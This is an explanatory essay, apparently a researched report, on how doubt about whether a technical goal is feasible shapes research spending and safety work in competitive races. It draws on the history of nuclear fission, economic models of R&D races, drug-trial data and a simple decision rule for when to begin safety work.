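# How doubt about technical feasibility changes investment and safety behaviour in research races

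## What does it mean to doubt that a goal can be reached, and why might it matter for safety?

Some technical goals are certainly reachable and only take time. Others may be impossible, and nobody can be sure until somebody succeeds. The Human Genome Project, an international effort to find the complete set of human genes, had a reachable goal. Its planners could set a budget of about $3 billion and a target date of 30 September 2005, according to the encyclopedia entry *Human Genome Project*. The work ran from 1990 to 2003, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The planners could also prepare for problems the science might cause. The US National Human Genome Research Institute set aside 5 percent of its research money each year for work on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics, and hoped to have solutions ready before the new science entered health care.

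Before 1939, physicists knew that atoms held enormous energy, but many thought nobody would ever get it out in useful amounts. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a friend that if such a thing were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as ours. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he added. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report the remark in *Nuclear Fission*, their history of how scientists received the discovery that proved him wrong. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. By the following summer, the German army had an office for nuclear research, and British officials had gone looking for Belgian uranium.

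Doubt like Rutherford's may lead developers to neglect safety and then rush once the goal proves reachable. The histories of fission and the genome project raise this possibility but don't settle it, because they differ in far more than doubt. The genome project was a planned public programme, while fission arrived on the eve of a world war.

### Four doubts that people confuse

Feasibility doubt is uncertainty about whether anyone can reach a technical goal at all, whatever they spend on it. Niels Bohr expressed this doubt in 1936, when he said that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more he and his colleagues learned about nuclear reactions. People who believe a goal can be reached may still be unsure when it will be, which is timing doubt. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably take atomic energy into their hands, perhaps soon,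 perhaps after a century. He still told scientists to take responsibility for the consequences straight away.

People can also doubt that a goal is worth reaching, even if they think it can be reached. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction years earlier, believed in January 1939 that fission might yield bombs, but he did not expect nuclear power to cover its costs. People who agreed that nuclear energy would become available could still disagree about the danger. In 1919 the physicist Oliver Lodge looked forward to a clean fuel, though he expected occasional explosions, while the engineer Charles Parsons feared what uncontrolled use of the energy would do.

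Each doubt gives developers a different reason to delay safety work. Someone who doubts only the timing knows the work will be needed and has to decide when to start. Someone who doubts feasibility may be paying for protection against a machine that is never built. If the prize looks small, fewer developers will compete for it. If nobody sees a danger, safety work may not begin even when the goal is clearly feasible, close and valuable.

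People often seem to confuse different types of uncertainty. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Project Uncertainty* describes a study of 16 projects, from drug development to airship building, whose managers consistently failed to see that different types of uncertainty need different handling. The categories managers use can also omit some risks. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Implementing a Learning Plan to Counter Project Uncertainty* lists technical, market, organizational and resource uncertainties, which are all threats to the project. The list does not include danger to people outside it.

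A project can involve doubt about both feasibility and timing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a project whose first stage may be impossible and whose second stage is feasible but slow. A developer who completes the first stage knows that the project can be finished, but not how long the rest will take.

### Races, hazard rates and beliefs

A research race is a competition in which finishing first, or early, brings a much larger reward than finishing later. Such races can run under either kind of doubt. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* contrasts the 1970s race to make synthetic human insulin, in which each stage seemed feasible and only the dates were uncertain, with the race for cold fusion (nuclear fusion at room temperature). In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced cold fusion on the basis of one unverified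 experiment because they believed a rival team was close. Economists call this preemption: acting early for fear that a rival will act first. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed. The episode shows that researchers can rush even when doubt is at its greatest.

Economists use a hazard rate to describe the chance per unit of time that an event, usually a discovery but sometimes a disaster, will happen, given that it has not happened yet. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a simple hazard rate in a two-player game. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so a game that had lasted ten rounds was no more likely to end after the next round than one that had lasted six.

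Under pure timing doubt with a constant hazard rate, then, failure teaches nothing. Under feasibility doubt every failure is evidence. Let *p* be a developer's starting belief, the probability that the goal is feasible, and let *h* be the hazard rate if it is. After *t* years of steady work without success the belief has fallen to

*p*·e^(−*ht*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−*ht*)).

The numerator is the chance that the goal is feasible and has not yet been reached. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the goal was never feasible. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) uses a version of this formula that also allows for changes in effort and for experiments whose results take years to arrive.

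Two hypothetical developers both start out expecting success at a rate of 5 percent a year. One is certain that the goal is feasible. The other thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is feasible, and that if it is, the rate is 10 percent a year.

| Situation | Certain developer: expected rate of success | Doubting developer: belief | Doubting developer: expected rate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
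| At the start | 5% a year | 50% | 5% a year |
| After 10 years of failure | 5% a year | 27% | 2.7% a year |
| After 20 years of failure | 5% a year | 12% | 1.2% a year |
| After proof that it can be done | 5% a year | 100% | 10% a year |

If a goal is proved feasible after twenty years without success, the doubting developer's expectations rise to more than eight times their previous level, while the developer who was already certain it was feasible has learned nothing about the odds. Doubt about feasibility can therefore lead to long neglect followed by a sudden revision, even when everyone reasons sensibly.

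Teams had been searching for planets around stars like the Sun since the 1970s. Klein and colleagues point out that by 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate, years of finding nothing had lowered hopes and driven off many competitors. Queloz and Michel Mayor found the first such planet in 1995.

A rival's success can therefore encourage a firm as well as set it back. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, observes that it puts the firm further behind but also suggests that the problem is easier than the firm feared: "If you can do that, why not me?" However, firms may not learn of a rival's success. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), which uses the example of self-driving cars, allows for conclusive evidence that the goal can or cannot be reached, and for companies that cannot see each other's breakthroughs. One company may therefore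 stop doubting that the goal can be reached long before its rivals or its regulator have any reason to.

### What safety work is, and who has to do it

Safety work means research, testing, standards and protective measures that reduce the harm a technology does once it works. The definition is broad because the work differs between fields. For fusion power it includes rules for reactors. For quantum computing it is mostly replacement encryption, because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. Cancer treatments need trials in patients, self-driving cars need road testing, and advanced AI needs research on keeping systems reliable and under control.

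How a race affects safety depends on who does the safety work. Drug and car companies test their own products, and testing takes time they could spend getting ahead, so a race can directly pressure them to test less. Banks, governments and software makers must replace the encryption that quantum computers could break, but most of them are not building those computers. Competition among the builders gives a bank no reason to skip a step, though it can bring the bank's deadline forward. If the bank is late, the cause is more likely its own doubt, the expense, or a habit of waiting for somebody else to go first. Regulators, who are also outside the race, set the rules for fusion. In AI, both the competing laboratories and outside researchers do safety work, so competition can pressure the laboratories to do less of it or leave the outside researchers less time for it.

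### Three claims and how to test them

The hypothesis is that doubt reduces safety work more than it reduces research, that this doubt ends suddenly, and that the time left is then too short to catch up on safety, with competition shortening it further.

**Doubt may cut safety work more than research.** A small safety budget is weak evidence for this, because doubt cuts research too. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that reduce their research as they keep failing and may leave the race. Better evidence would be a ratio of safety work to research that falls when belief in the goal is low and recovers when belief rises. This pattern is plausible because research towards a doubtful goal often has other benefits, whereas protection against a machine that never works is mostly wasted. The physicists of the 1920s, for example, wanted to understand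 the atom and would have carried on with no hope of getting energy from it. Postponing safety work also has an option value, which is the benefit of waiting to find out whether the work is needed.

A steady ratio would count against the claim, and so would doubters who prepare anyway. Szilard filed patents on a chain reaction from 1934 and assigned the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it out of print, but he believed in it far more than his colleagues did, so his caution fits the claim rather well. Rutherford is closer to a counterexample. Around 1930 he suggested to the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether he meant it or was just chatting. Budgets are also an imperfect measure. Dolan, Lee and Cho, writing on the genome programme, ask whether policy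 in the public interest can exist within a set-aside from the research institute's own budget.

If doubt lifts suddenly, dated records of what experts believed and funders paid should jump around one result. A slow rise over many years would count against the claim. Fission shows both patterns, depending on which goal one asks about. When Robert Oppenheimer first heard the news in 1939, he "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signals on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking of bombs. Doubt about the bomb itself lasted much longer. Niels Bohr argued that April that building one would take the entire efforts of a country, and it was not until the spring of 1940 that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of the right uranium would be enough.

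**The time left is too short, and competition shortens it.** This claim compares two lengths of time. The lead time is how long safety work takes from its start until it protects anyone. The warning window runs from convincing evidence that a goal is feasible to the first use that can do serious harm. Lead times longer than the window would support the claim, together with a rapid rise in effort and the number of developers after that evidence appears, while developers compress, skip or delay safety work. To show that competition is to blame, one would also want evidence that developers with close rivals cut safety work more than developers without them.

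The length of the window depends on what counts as convincing evidence that the goal can be reached. For the atomic bomb, it was about six and a half years from the discovery of fission, a little over five from the Frisch and Peierls calculation, and under three from the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Anyone testing the claim should therefore decide what counts as convincing evidence before looking at the outcome. Competition clearly damaged one safety measure in fission research. In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb. Several laboratories agreed, but a French team submitted its paper anyway and the agreement collapsed. Self-censorship became effective in the United States only in mid-1940. However, fear of Germany drove much of what happened, and peacetime races have no equivalent.

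Safety work that finishes in time would count against the third claim. Competition that makes developers more careful would also count against it, and this is quite possible in theory. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. It finds that competition among those companies generally raises investment in safety, because they want safer models and the provider can charge more for them.

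### Other reasons for neglecting safety

Developers neglect safety for many reasons unrelated to feasibility, including that other people may bear the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. This incentive problem exists both before and after a breakthrough. If a company's safety effort stays just as low once everyone knows the goal is feasible, doubt probably wasn't the cause.

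Shortage of money can also make safety worse. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates at firms rise with debt and after bad shocks to cash flow, and fall after good ones. This suggests that a breakthrough that attracts investors should improve safety, but it also makes the prize worth more, which can tempt firms to neglect safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in American metal mines. Shocks that only brought in cash lowered injuries, but higher metal prices substantially raised injuries and breaches of safety rules, so the temptation generally outweighed the benefit of extra cash. Mines differ from laboratories, but the result is relevant to research because a breakthrough can have both effects at once.

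Overconfidence can look like doubt, since both leave safety work undone. In 1922 the chemist and physicist Francis Aston expected that people would one day release atomic energy. He thought the chance of detonating all the water on Earth was too remote to take seriously, and he compared people who wanted to suppress such research to apelike ancestors grumbling about cooked food. Rutherford was also unworried, but because he saw no hope of releasing the energy. Telling such people apart requires evidence of what they said at the time about the odds of success, and later memoirs are a poor substitute.

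A developer's position in the race may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* set out to separate the effects of players' attitudes to risk, the level of risk and their position, and its title attributes unsafe development to falling behind. If that carries over to real races, developers who are behind should be the first to cut corners on safety. Doubt about feasibility, by contrast, should affect developers whether they are ahead or behind.

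### A small and selected sample

Fusion, quantum computing, cancer research and self-driving cars are the technologies on which one can most easily test these ideas before turning to AI, but their fame makes them a biased sample. People remember goals that attracted large sums and kept showing promise. They tend to forget goals that came to nothing, including those for which postponing safety work was right. For example, a safety programme for cold fusion power plants begun in 1989 would have protected nobody. For other goals, it is still unclear whether success is possible. *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) reports that materials still need extreme cold or extreme pressure to carry current without resistance. Nobody can yet say whether a company that ignores the hazards of a version that works in everyday conditions is being negligent or sensible.

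Hindsight makes this worse. Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission* notes how easy it is to argue afterwards that most discoveries could have come sooner. It is just as easy to argue that the warnings were clear. Fission is also a hand-picked example, and one of the most dramatic.

Four cases can show whether doubt ever leads to neglect, how it does so, and whether the safety work was late for some other reason, but they are too few to show how often doubt has this effect.

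## How does doubt change what rivals spend on the research itself?

Economists began modelling research races in earnest around 1980, mainly to understand patents. In the classic version, several firms work on the same invention, and the first to succeed gets the patent while the others get nothing. The firms know that the invention is possible but not when one of them will succeed, so failure doesn't make them more pessimistic. Hussain reviews models of this kind by Loury, by Lee and Wilde, and by Reinganum. Effort stays constant throughout the race in Lee and Wilde's model and rises in Reinganum's.

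A firm in such a race may still give up because it is behind. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that a tiny lead can make the follower drop out, even if the follower still has some chance of winning. The result can fail when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, or when the race has several stages and the follower can overtake.

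These models, and the later ones that add doubt about feasibility, include no choice about safety. Firms decide how hard to work, when to quit and, in some versions, what to tell their rivals, and the worst outcome is wasted money. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by contrast, advancing the technology creates a risk of disaster that all the firms share. Models without this risk can still show how much doubt alone reduces research, which is the baseline needed to test whether doubt reduces safety work even more.

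### When a rival's success is good news

Choi was the first to ask what happens when firms don't know whether the invention is possible. A rival's early success can encourage a firm or set it back, depending on how much the firm doubted beforehand that the invention was possible.

Two equally able firms are working on an invention with two steps, and neither ever quits. The first step may be impossible, but the second is certainly feasible. Each step takes the same time on average if it is feasible. A firm that gives the first step a 12 percent chance of being feasible has a 6 percent chance of winning, because it would win half the time if the step is feasible. Then its rival completes the first step, which proves that the step is feasible. To win, the firm now has to finish the first step before the rival finishes the second, and then beat the rival to the second step. It has an even chance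 of doing each, so its chance of winning has risen from 6 percent to 25 percent.

If the firm had started out 90 percent confident, the same news would have cut its chance of winning from 45 percent to 25 percent. In this race, a rival's breakthrough raises the firm's chance if the firm was less than 50 percent confident beforehand, and the greater its doubt, the larger the rise. Hussain notes that the follower in Choi's model speeds up, whereas in the older theory it slows down or leaves.

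### How failure wears effort down

Choi's firms do not choose how hard to work. Malueg and Tsutsui gave firms that choice and found that effort falls as failures accumulate, but they had to rely mostly on numerical simulations. Hussain later found an exact formula. In his model a firm's chance of success is zero if the goal is infeasible, and proportional to its research intensity if the goal is feasible. Spending rises with the square of intensity, so working twice as fast costs four times as much. Firms can see what their rivals have spent, and they revise their beliefs as the race goes on without a winner. The result is

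research intensity = belief in feasibility × the intensity the firm would choose if it were certain.

Hussain writes *p*₀ for the starting probability that the goal is *in*feasible, so the belief in feasibility starts at 1 − *p*₀. If *n* firms compete for a prize *W*, the interest rate is *r*, and λ measures how productive research is when the goal is feasible, then each firm's intensity at time *t* is

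(1 − *p*(*t*)) · 2λ(*n* − 1)*W*·e^(*rt*) / (2*n* − 1).

Here *p*(*t*) is the current probability that the goal is infeasible. The part before the dot is therefore the probability that it is feasible, and the part after the dot is the intensity under certainty.

Extra effort pays off only if the goal is feasible, so the expected benefit of working a little faster is proportional to the firm's confidence in feasibility. The cost of working a little faster is proportional to the firm's current pace. A firm that is 50 percent confident therefore works at half the pace of a firm that is certain. Spending is proportional to the square of the pace, so the less confident firm spends only a quarter as much. At 12 percent confidence, a firm spends less than 2 percent as much as one that is certain.

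This makes a small safety budget even weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears. A developer who thinks the odds are even could spend three quarters less on safety than one who is certain, even if its safety work had fallen no further than its research. These proportions depend on Hussain's assumption of a squared cost curve, and would change with a different one.

Whether firms eventually quit depends on their running costs. In Malueg and Tsutsui's model, firms pay a fixed cost for every moment they stay in the race, and they quit once success seems too unlikely to justify it. Hussain leaves this cost out, so his firms never quit. Their effort settles at a low level equal to *r*/*n*λ, which he uses to explain why a few scientists kept working on cold fusion. However, this level depends on his choice to discount the costs of research but not the prize, which makes research cheaper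 relative to the prize every year. If the interest rate is zero, the steady level is zero too. Personal conviction may explain the scientists' persistence better than the formula does.

### Ten years without success

Suppose the doubting developer from the earlier example, who starts with a 50 percent belief that the goal is feasible and faces a hazard rate of 10 percent a year if it is, now has an identical rival. If both work at a steady pace, 2*ht* replaces *ht* in the formula for belief. After ten years without success, each firm's belief that the goal is feasible falls to 12 percent, compared with 27 percent for the lone developer. This holds as long as each firm can see that the other has failed and the goal is feasible either for both of them or for neither.

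Firms that follow Hussain's rule would slow down as they lost confidence, and would therefore learn more slowly. The table applies his rule to the same example, with an interest rate of zero, and adds a third firm. It measures a firm's effort by the yearly chance of success the effort would bring if the goal were feasible.

| Years without success | Two firms: belief | Two firms: effort of each | Three firms: belief | Three firms: effort of each |
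|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 39% | 3.9% | 33% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 31% | 3.1% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 21% | 2.1% | 14% | 1.6% |

Adding a third firm makes each firm work harder at first, because a slow firm is now more likely to lose the prize. Each firm's starting effort rises by 20 percent and, with the extra firm, total effort rises by 80 percent, so bad news builds up almost twice as fast. After about five years, the loss of confidence outweighs the pressure of competition, and each firm in the three-firm race does less than each firm in the two-firm race, though the three together still do more than the two together. Hussain proves that such a crossing always happens if the race goes on long enough, and he warns that statistical studies of competition and innovation could find opposite results depending on the period they cover.

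Firms can grow more confident that a goal is feasible the longer they go without news. This happens in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* because proof that the goal is infeasible would arrive faster than proof that it is feasible, so hearing nothing is a good sign. The same may be true in fields where researchers would quickly find any fatal flaw. The long decline in effort occurs in fields where success is the only decisive evidence.

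### What proof of feasibility does to effort

If somebody proves after ten years that the goal is feasible, Hussain's rule has each of two firms go from 31 percent of its full intensity to 100 percent, which means about three times the effort and ten times the spending. With three firms that had also slowed down along the way, spending would rise about nineteenfold. Competition makes the jump bigger because it makes firms more pessimistic before the proof arrives. If the two firms had instead kept a steady pace for the ten years, their belief that the goal is feasible would have fallen to 12 percent, and proof would justify about eight times the intensity and seventy times the spending that this belief justifies.

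Doubt can also reduce the number of firms that enter the race. Hussain calculates that if the prize is worth fifteen times the fixed cost each firm pays to enter, eight firms will enter when the goal is certainly feasible, four when they think the odds are even, and two when they give it a 20 percent chance, with no race below that.

But the jump in spending can never happen in the models of Hussain and of Malueg and Tsutsui. They have only one stage, so the first proof that the goal is feasible is the winning invention, which ends the race. Spending can jump only if something worth winning remains after the proof. That could happen if there is a further stage between a working principle and a product, if firms that finish late still earn a reward, or if the proof comes from somebody outside the race, such as a university.

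Choi's model has the stages but doesn't let firms choose their effort, and Hussain leaves a model with both to future work. The tenfold rise is therefore an inference from two kinds of model. It is probably too high for the firms that didn't make the breakthrough, because they now know that the goal is feasible but are also behind. In the two-step race above, such a firm would win only a quarter of the time, compared with half in a level race.

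Dividing a project into stages can also change how long firms keep trying before they have proof that it can work. In *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, Dosis and Muthoo (2019) study a two-stage race for a project that may not be viable. They find that firms may experiment too much when the product's value is fairly low and may stop too early when it is high.

### A sudden wave without a breakthrough

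Research can also take off suddenly without any new discovery. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms that can each start a research project at any time but cannot recover the money they spend on it. The value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably, which gives both firms a reason to wait. Each firm also knows that starting could set off a race, because the other may have to follow at once to avoid losing the patent.

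Under some conditions, both firms prefer to delay investing for even longer than a firm with no rival would, and then invest at the same time. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end and the sprint begins. Under other conditions, one firm invests first and its rival follows later. Greater uncertainty about the patent's value makes the long joint delay more likely.

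Weeds offers this as an alternative to Choi's explanation for waves of research that end a period of stagnation. The firms in her model are unsure what the patent will be worth and when the discovery will come, but they have no doubt that it can be made. A sudden rise in spending therefore does not by itself show that doubt about feasibility has lifted. Its timing can help to tell the two explanations apart. Rivals should speed up after a technical result if Choi is right, but if Weeds is right they may speed up after a competitor commits its money, even if no experiment has changed their view of feasibility.

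### Who is still in the race when the doubt lifts

The firms in these models mostly share the same beliefs, but real developers disagree. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) shows that disagreement can favour the firm that knows less. In its model, an established firm and a startup have equal costs and ability. Before the race, each gets a private hint about whether the goal is feasible, and the established firm's hint is more reliable. Each firm stays in as long as its belief that the goal is feasible, multiplied by the hazard rate and the value of the prize, is higher than its running cost. A firm that quits cannot come back, and its rival sees it leave.

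Suppose both firms start from even odds, and the established firm's hints are right 80 percent of the time while the startup's are right 60 percent of the time. The established firm gets a bad hint, which lowers its belief that the goal is feasible to 20 percent, and the startup gets a good one. If research is worth the cost down to a belief of 15 percent and each firm's hazard rate is 10 percent a year, the established firm quits after about 1.7 years. The startup sees this and works out that its rival must have had a bad hint. It becomes less hopeful, but its own good hint keeps its belief above 15 percent, so it carries on alone for about four more years. If the goal is feasible, only the startup can discover it during that time.

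The startup doesn't face the same disadvantage when the established firm has a good hint and the startup has a bad one. In that case, each learns the other's hint before quitting, and they leave together. The established firm is at a disadvantage because it has less reason to wait and learn from a poorly informed rival. The startup's advantage disappears if firms cannot see each other quit. Ignorance is also not useful in itself, since each firm would still earn more if its own information were better.

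When a doubtful goal proves feasible, the developers still working on it tend to be those who had private reasons for hope, and outsiders looking back may mistake them for overconfident. Awaya and Krishna make this point about Silicon Valley founders, whose apparent recklessness could be a rational response to what they know.

### A breakthrough that nobody hears about

Choi assumes that firms know when a rival has completed an early stage. Song and Zhao drop this assumption in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*. In their two-stage race, a firm that solves the doubtful first stage can publish the solution for a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. The firm can instead keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone, but the rival may then solve the first stage as well and claim a share of the reward.

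Whether the firm publishes its solution depends on how long the race has lasted. Early on, it publishes because the rival will stay in the race for a long time and may well find the solution itself. Later, it keeps the solution secret because the rival is discouraged and close to quitting, and publishing would reveal that the goal is feasible. If nobody has succeeded by a certain date, both firms leave the race.

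Song and Zhao give a numerical example, in which we can set the unit of time at ten years. Both firms start out 80 percent sure that the first stage is feasible, and if it is, the hazard rate of success is 10 percent a year. They publish any success in the first year, hide any success in the next two, and quit just before the end of the third. If research costs a quarter as much, they stay for about fifteen years but still hide only successes from the last two years.

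Rivals can also give up too soon. In the expensive version, the two firms quit after a combined 5.9 years of fruitless work, while a single firm would put in 6.9. Each firm worries that the other has already solved the first stage in secret and will take half of the reward. In the cheap version, the two firms together last slightly longer than a single firm would, because a rival's silence is weaker evidence of failure when the rival may be hiding a success.

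The secrecy counts against the idea that doubt lifts suddenly for everyone. A breakthrough after a long run of failures would surprise people most, but it is also the kind a firm has most reason to hide. Until the news got out, its rival would keep losing hope and there would be no general surge of research.

### Do firms react this way in practice?

Drug development is a good place to check, because companies publicly report which drugs they are testing and which they have dropped. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Phase II trials are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. He looked at whether a company became more likely to drop its project in the two quarters after a competitor dropped one.

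A competitor's failure could encourage a company to continue if the two drugs were for the same disease, because it now has one rival fewer. It could also lead the company to quit if the drugs worked through the same biological mechanism, because that mechanism may not work. Krieger separated these effects by comparing different kinds of competitor. After the failure of a drug for the same disease with the same mechanism, companies were 109 percent more likely to drop their own project, a rise from an average of about 1.2 percent of projects per quarter to roughly 2.5 percent. The increase was 17 percent when the failed drug shared the mechanism but was for a different disease. There was no clear change when it was for the same disease but had a different mechanism.

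Bad news about feasibility therefore outweighed the good news of having one fewer competitor, as the models with doubt would predict. The main worry with this interpretation is that similar drugs may fail at about the same time without companies learning from each other. But Krieger found no increase in dropped projects in the three quarters before a competitor's announcement, and the results held when he looked only at projects too young to have finished their own trials. After Incyte's cancer drug failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited the competitor's failure, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own.

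Companies reacted less to a competitor's failure when they had better evidence of their own. When a competitor failed in phase II, they showed no significant reaction in projects that had already reached phase III, the last and largest stage of testing. This also fits the theory, since another firm's failure should matter most to firms that are still very uncertain.

Krieger found that projects with many competitors using the same mechanism were about 24 percent more likely to end at any given point in phase II, a pattern that Hussain's model leaves out. He suggests that companies are more willing to try risky drugs when they expect to learn from others, because they can stop early if a competitor fails. Rivals may therefore attract firms to a doubtful field as well as discourage those already in it. Krieger estimates that learning from competitors' failures redirected more than $2 billion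 of research money over the period, although this assumes that companies would have started the same projects anyway.

The study measures whether companies quit, which is a cruder measure than how hard they work. It also covers only failures, while the idea of a rush depends on how rivals respond to success. Some evidence suggests that they do build on it. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* finds that later patents most often cite the patents behind successful drugs, then those behind failed drugs, and then those with no test results. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) finds that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. Neither result shows how quickly money follows a breakthrough. Krieger left out successes because companies may announce them gradually, whereas they usually announce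 a failure all at once. If companies in other industries also announce successes gradually, their rivals' confidence may rise in steps, and spending would then rise more gradually than in models with a single conclusive proof.

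## When is it reasonable to put off safety work until the goal looks reachable?

For a developer with no rivals, doubt makes both research and safety work less attractive, because there is no prize if the goal is impossible and no harm if the machine never works. If Hussain's rule applies to both kinds of work, they shrink in the same proportion as confidence falls, so safety's share of the budget stays the same while the budget gets much smaller.

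If the share falls, something must make doubt hit safety work harder than research.

### Why safety work may fall further

A cheap experiment can be worth running even when the odds of success are too low to justify a full programme, because it shows whether the goal is feasible. The developer can continue if the experiment succeeds and save money by stopping if it fails. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its options open but builds no skill of its own, whereas one that runs a small pilot learns something before it commits.

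Safety work seldom shows whether the goal is reachable. Planning an evacuation for a reactor, for example, doesn't help engineers learn whether the reactor will run. But safety work can show whether a danger is real. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis before the first explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, uses this example.

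Safety work is also easier to postpone than research. A developer that postpones research delays finding out whether the goal is feasible. If it postpones only safety work, it can find out first and pay for protection only if it needs it. Environmental economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares it with the option value of waiting in business investment. Delay has this value when the future is uncertain, the commitment is hard to reverse and there is a chance to learn more. Spending on protection against a machine that may never work fits these conditions well, since the money can't be recovered if it doesn't.

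Delaying safety work may cause irreversible harm. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* models two opposing effects: the sunk cost of a policy favours acting later, while lasting damage favours acting sooner. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the cost effect is often larger, and revisits that result for damage that becomes irreversible past a tipping point, which is closer to the disasters that worry safety researchers. A delay also counts as a true option only if the possible loss is limited, a condition that *Pilot Early, Commit Late* takes from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal. A developer that risks a catastrophe by waiting doesn't meet that condition.

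Much of the benefit of safety work goes to other people, while the developer keeps a larger share of the prize. This weakens the developer's case for safety work at every level of confidence, but most when the developer doubts that the goal is reachable.

### A simple rule

The following rule is illustrative and uses invented numbers. Safety work costs *c* and averts harm *D*. The goal is feasible with probability *p*. If it is, there is a chance *q* that the warning window will be shorter than the lead time, so safety work that starts only after feasibility is proven will come too late.

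Starting now costs *c* whatever happens. A developer that waits pays nothing if the goal is infeasible. If the goal is feasible, it pays *c* after all, and with probability *q* it suffers the harm as well. The average cost of waiting is therefore

*p*(*c* + *qD*).

Starting now is better when *c* is less than this, which means

*D*/*c* > (1 − *p*)/(*pq*).

The left side is the ratio of the harm to the cost of preventing it. The table gives the ratio above which the developer should start safety work now.

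| Belief that the goal is feasible | Even chance of being too late (*q* = 0.5) | One chance in ten of being too late (*q* = 0.1) | Even chance of being too late, but the developer bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 90 | 180 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If *q* is zero, protection will always arrive in time, so waiting costs only *pc* and a developer with any doubt at all should wait, however terrible the harm would be. To decide whether to wait, a developer therefore needs some estimate of the warning window and the lead time, as well as the size of the danger. Cryptographers compare similar periods, using Mosca's inequality, when they decide how soon to replace encryption.

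Repeated failure makes waiting look better. In the earlier example, the lone doubting developer starts at even odds on feasibility, and its threshold is 2 when *q* is 0.5. The threshold rises to 5.4 after ten years without success and to about 15 after twenty. If the harm is ten times the cost, the developer should start safety work at the outset, but if it has not started after twenty years, it can reasonably keep waiting. Proof of feasibility then cuts the threshold to zero, and the developer should begin at once.

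The last column shows the results when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose the harm is fifty times the cost and *q* is 0.5. A developer that bore all the harm would start safety work once it saw a 4 percent chance of reaching the goal. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would wait until it saw a 29 percent chance. If its estimate is between 4 and 29 percent, the second developer benefits from a delay that is against everyone else's interests.

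The rule assumes that the developer will do the safety work once the goal proves feasible, that the work costs the same late as early, and that money is worth the same later as now. Rushed work will often cost more, which favours starting earlier, while interest on unspent money favours starting later. The rule also treats safety work as a single purchase, made in full or not at all. As the developer's belief that the goal is feasible falls, research declines gradually, but the safety budget drops from its full amount to zero at a single threshold. The safety share can therefore fall to zero even when the developer is not careless.

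### Work that may not fit

Early safety work can also fail because the developer prepares for the wrong machine. Let *u* be the chance that early work fits the system that somebody eventually builds. If it doesn't fit, the developer is in the same position as if it had waited, except that it has already spent *c*. The threshold becomes

(1/(*up*) − 1)/*q*.

Only the product of *u* and *p* matters. If *q* is 0.5, a developer that is certain the goal is reachable but gives its early safety work a 10% chance of fitting needs the harm to be 18 times the cost for that work to be worthwhile. The threshold is the same for a developer that gives the goal a 10% chance and is certain its work will fit. It is 6 if both chances are 50%, and 38 if the goal has a 50% chance and the work has a 10% chance of fitting. Developers with no doubt about feasibility can therefore still have good reason to wait.

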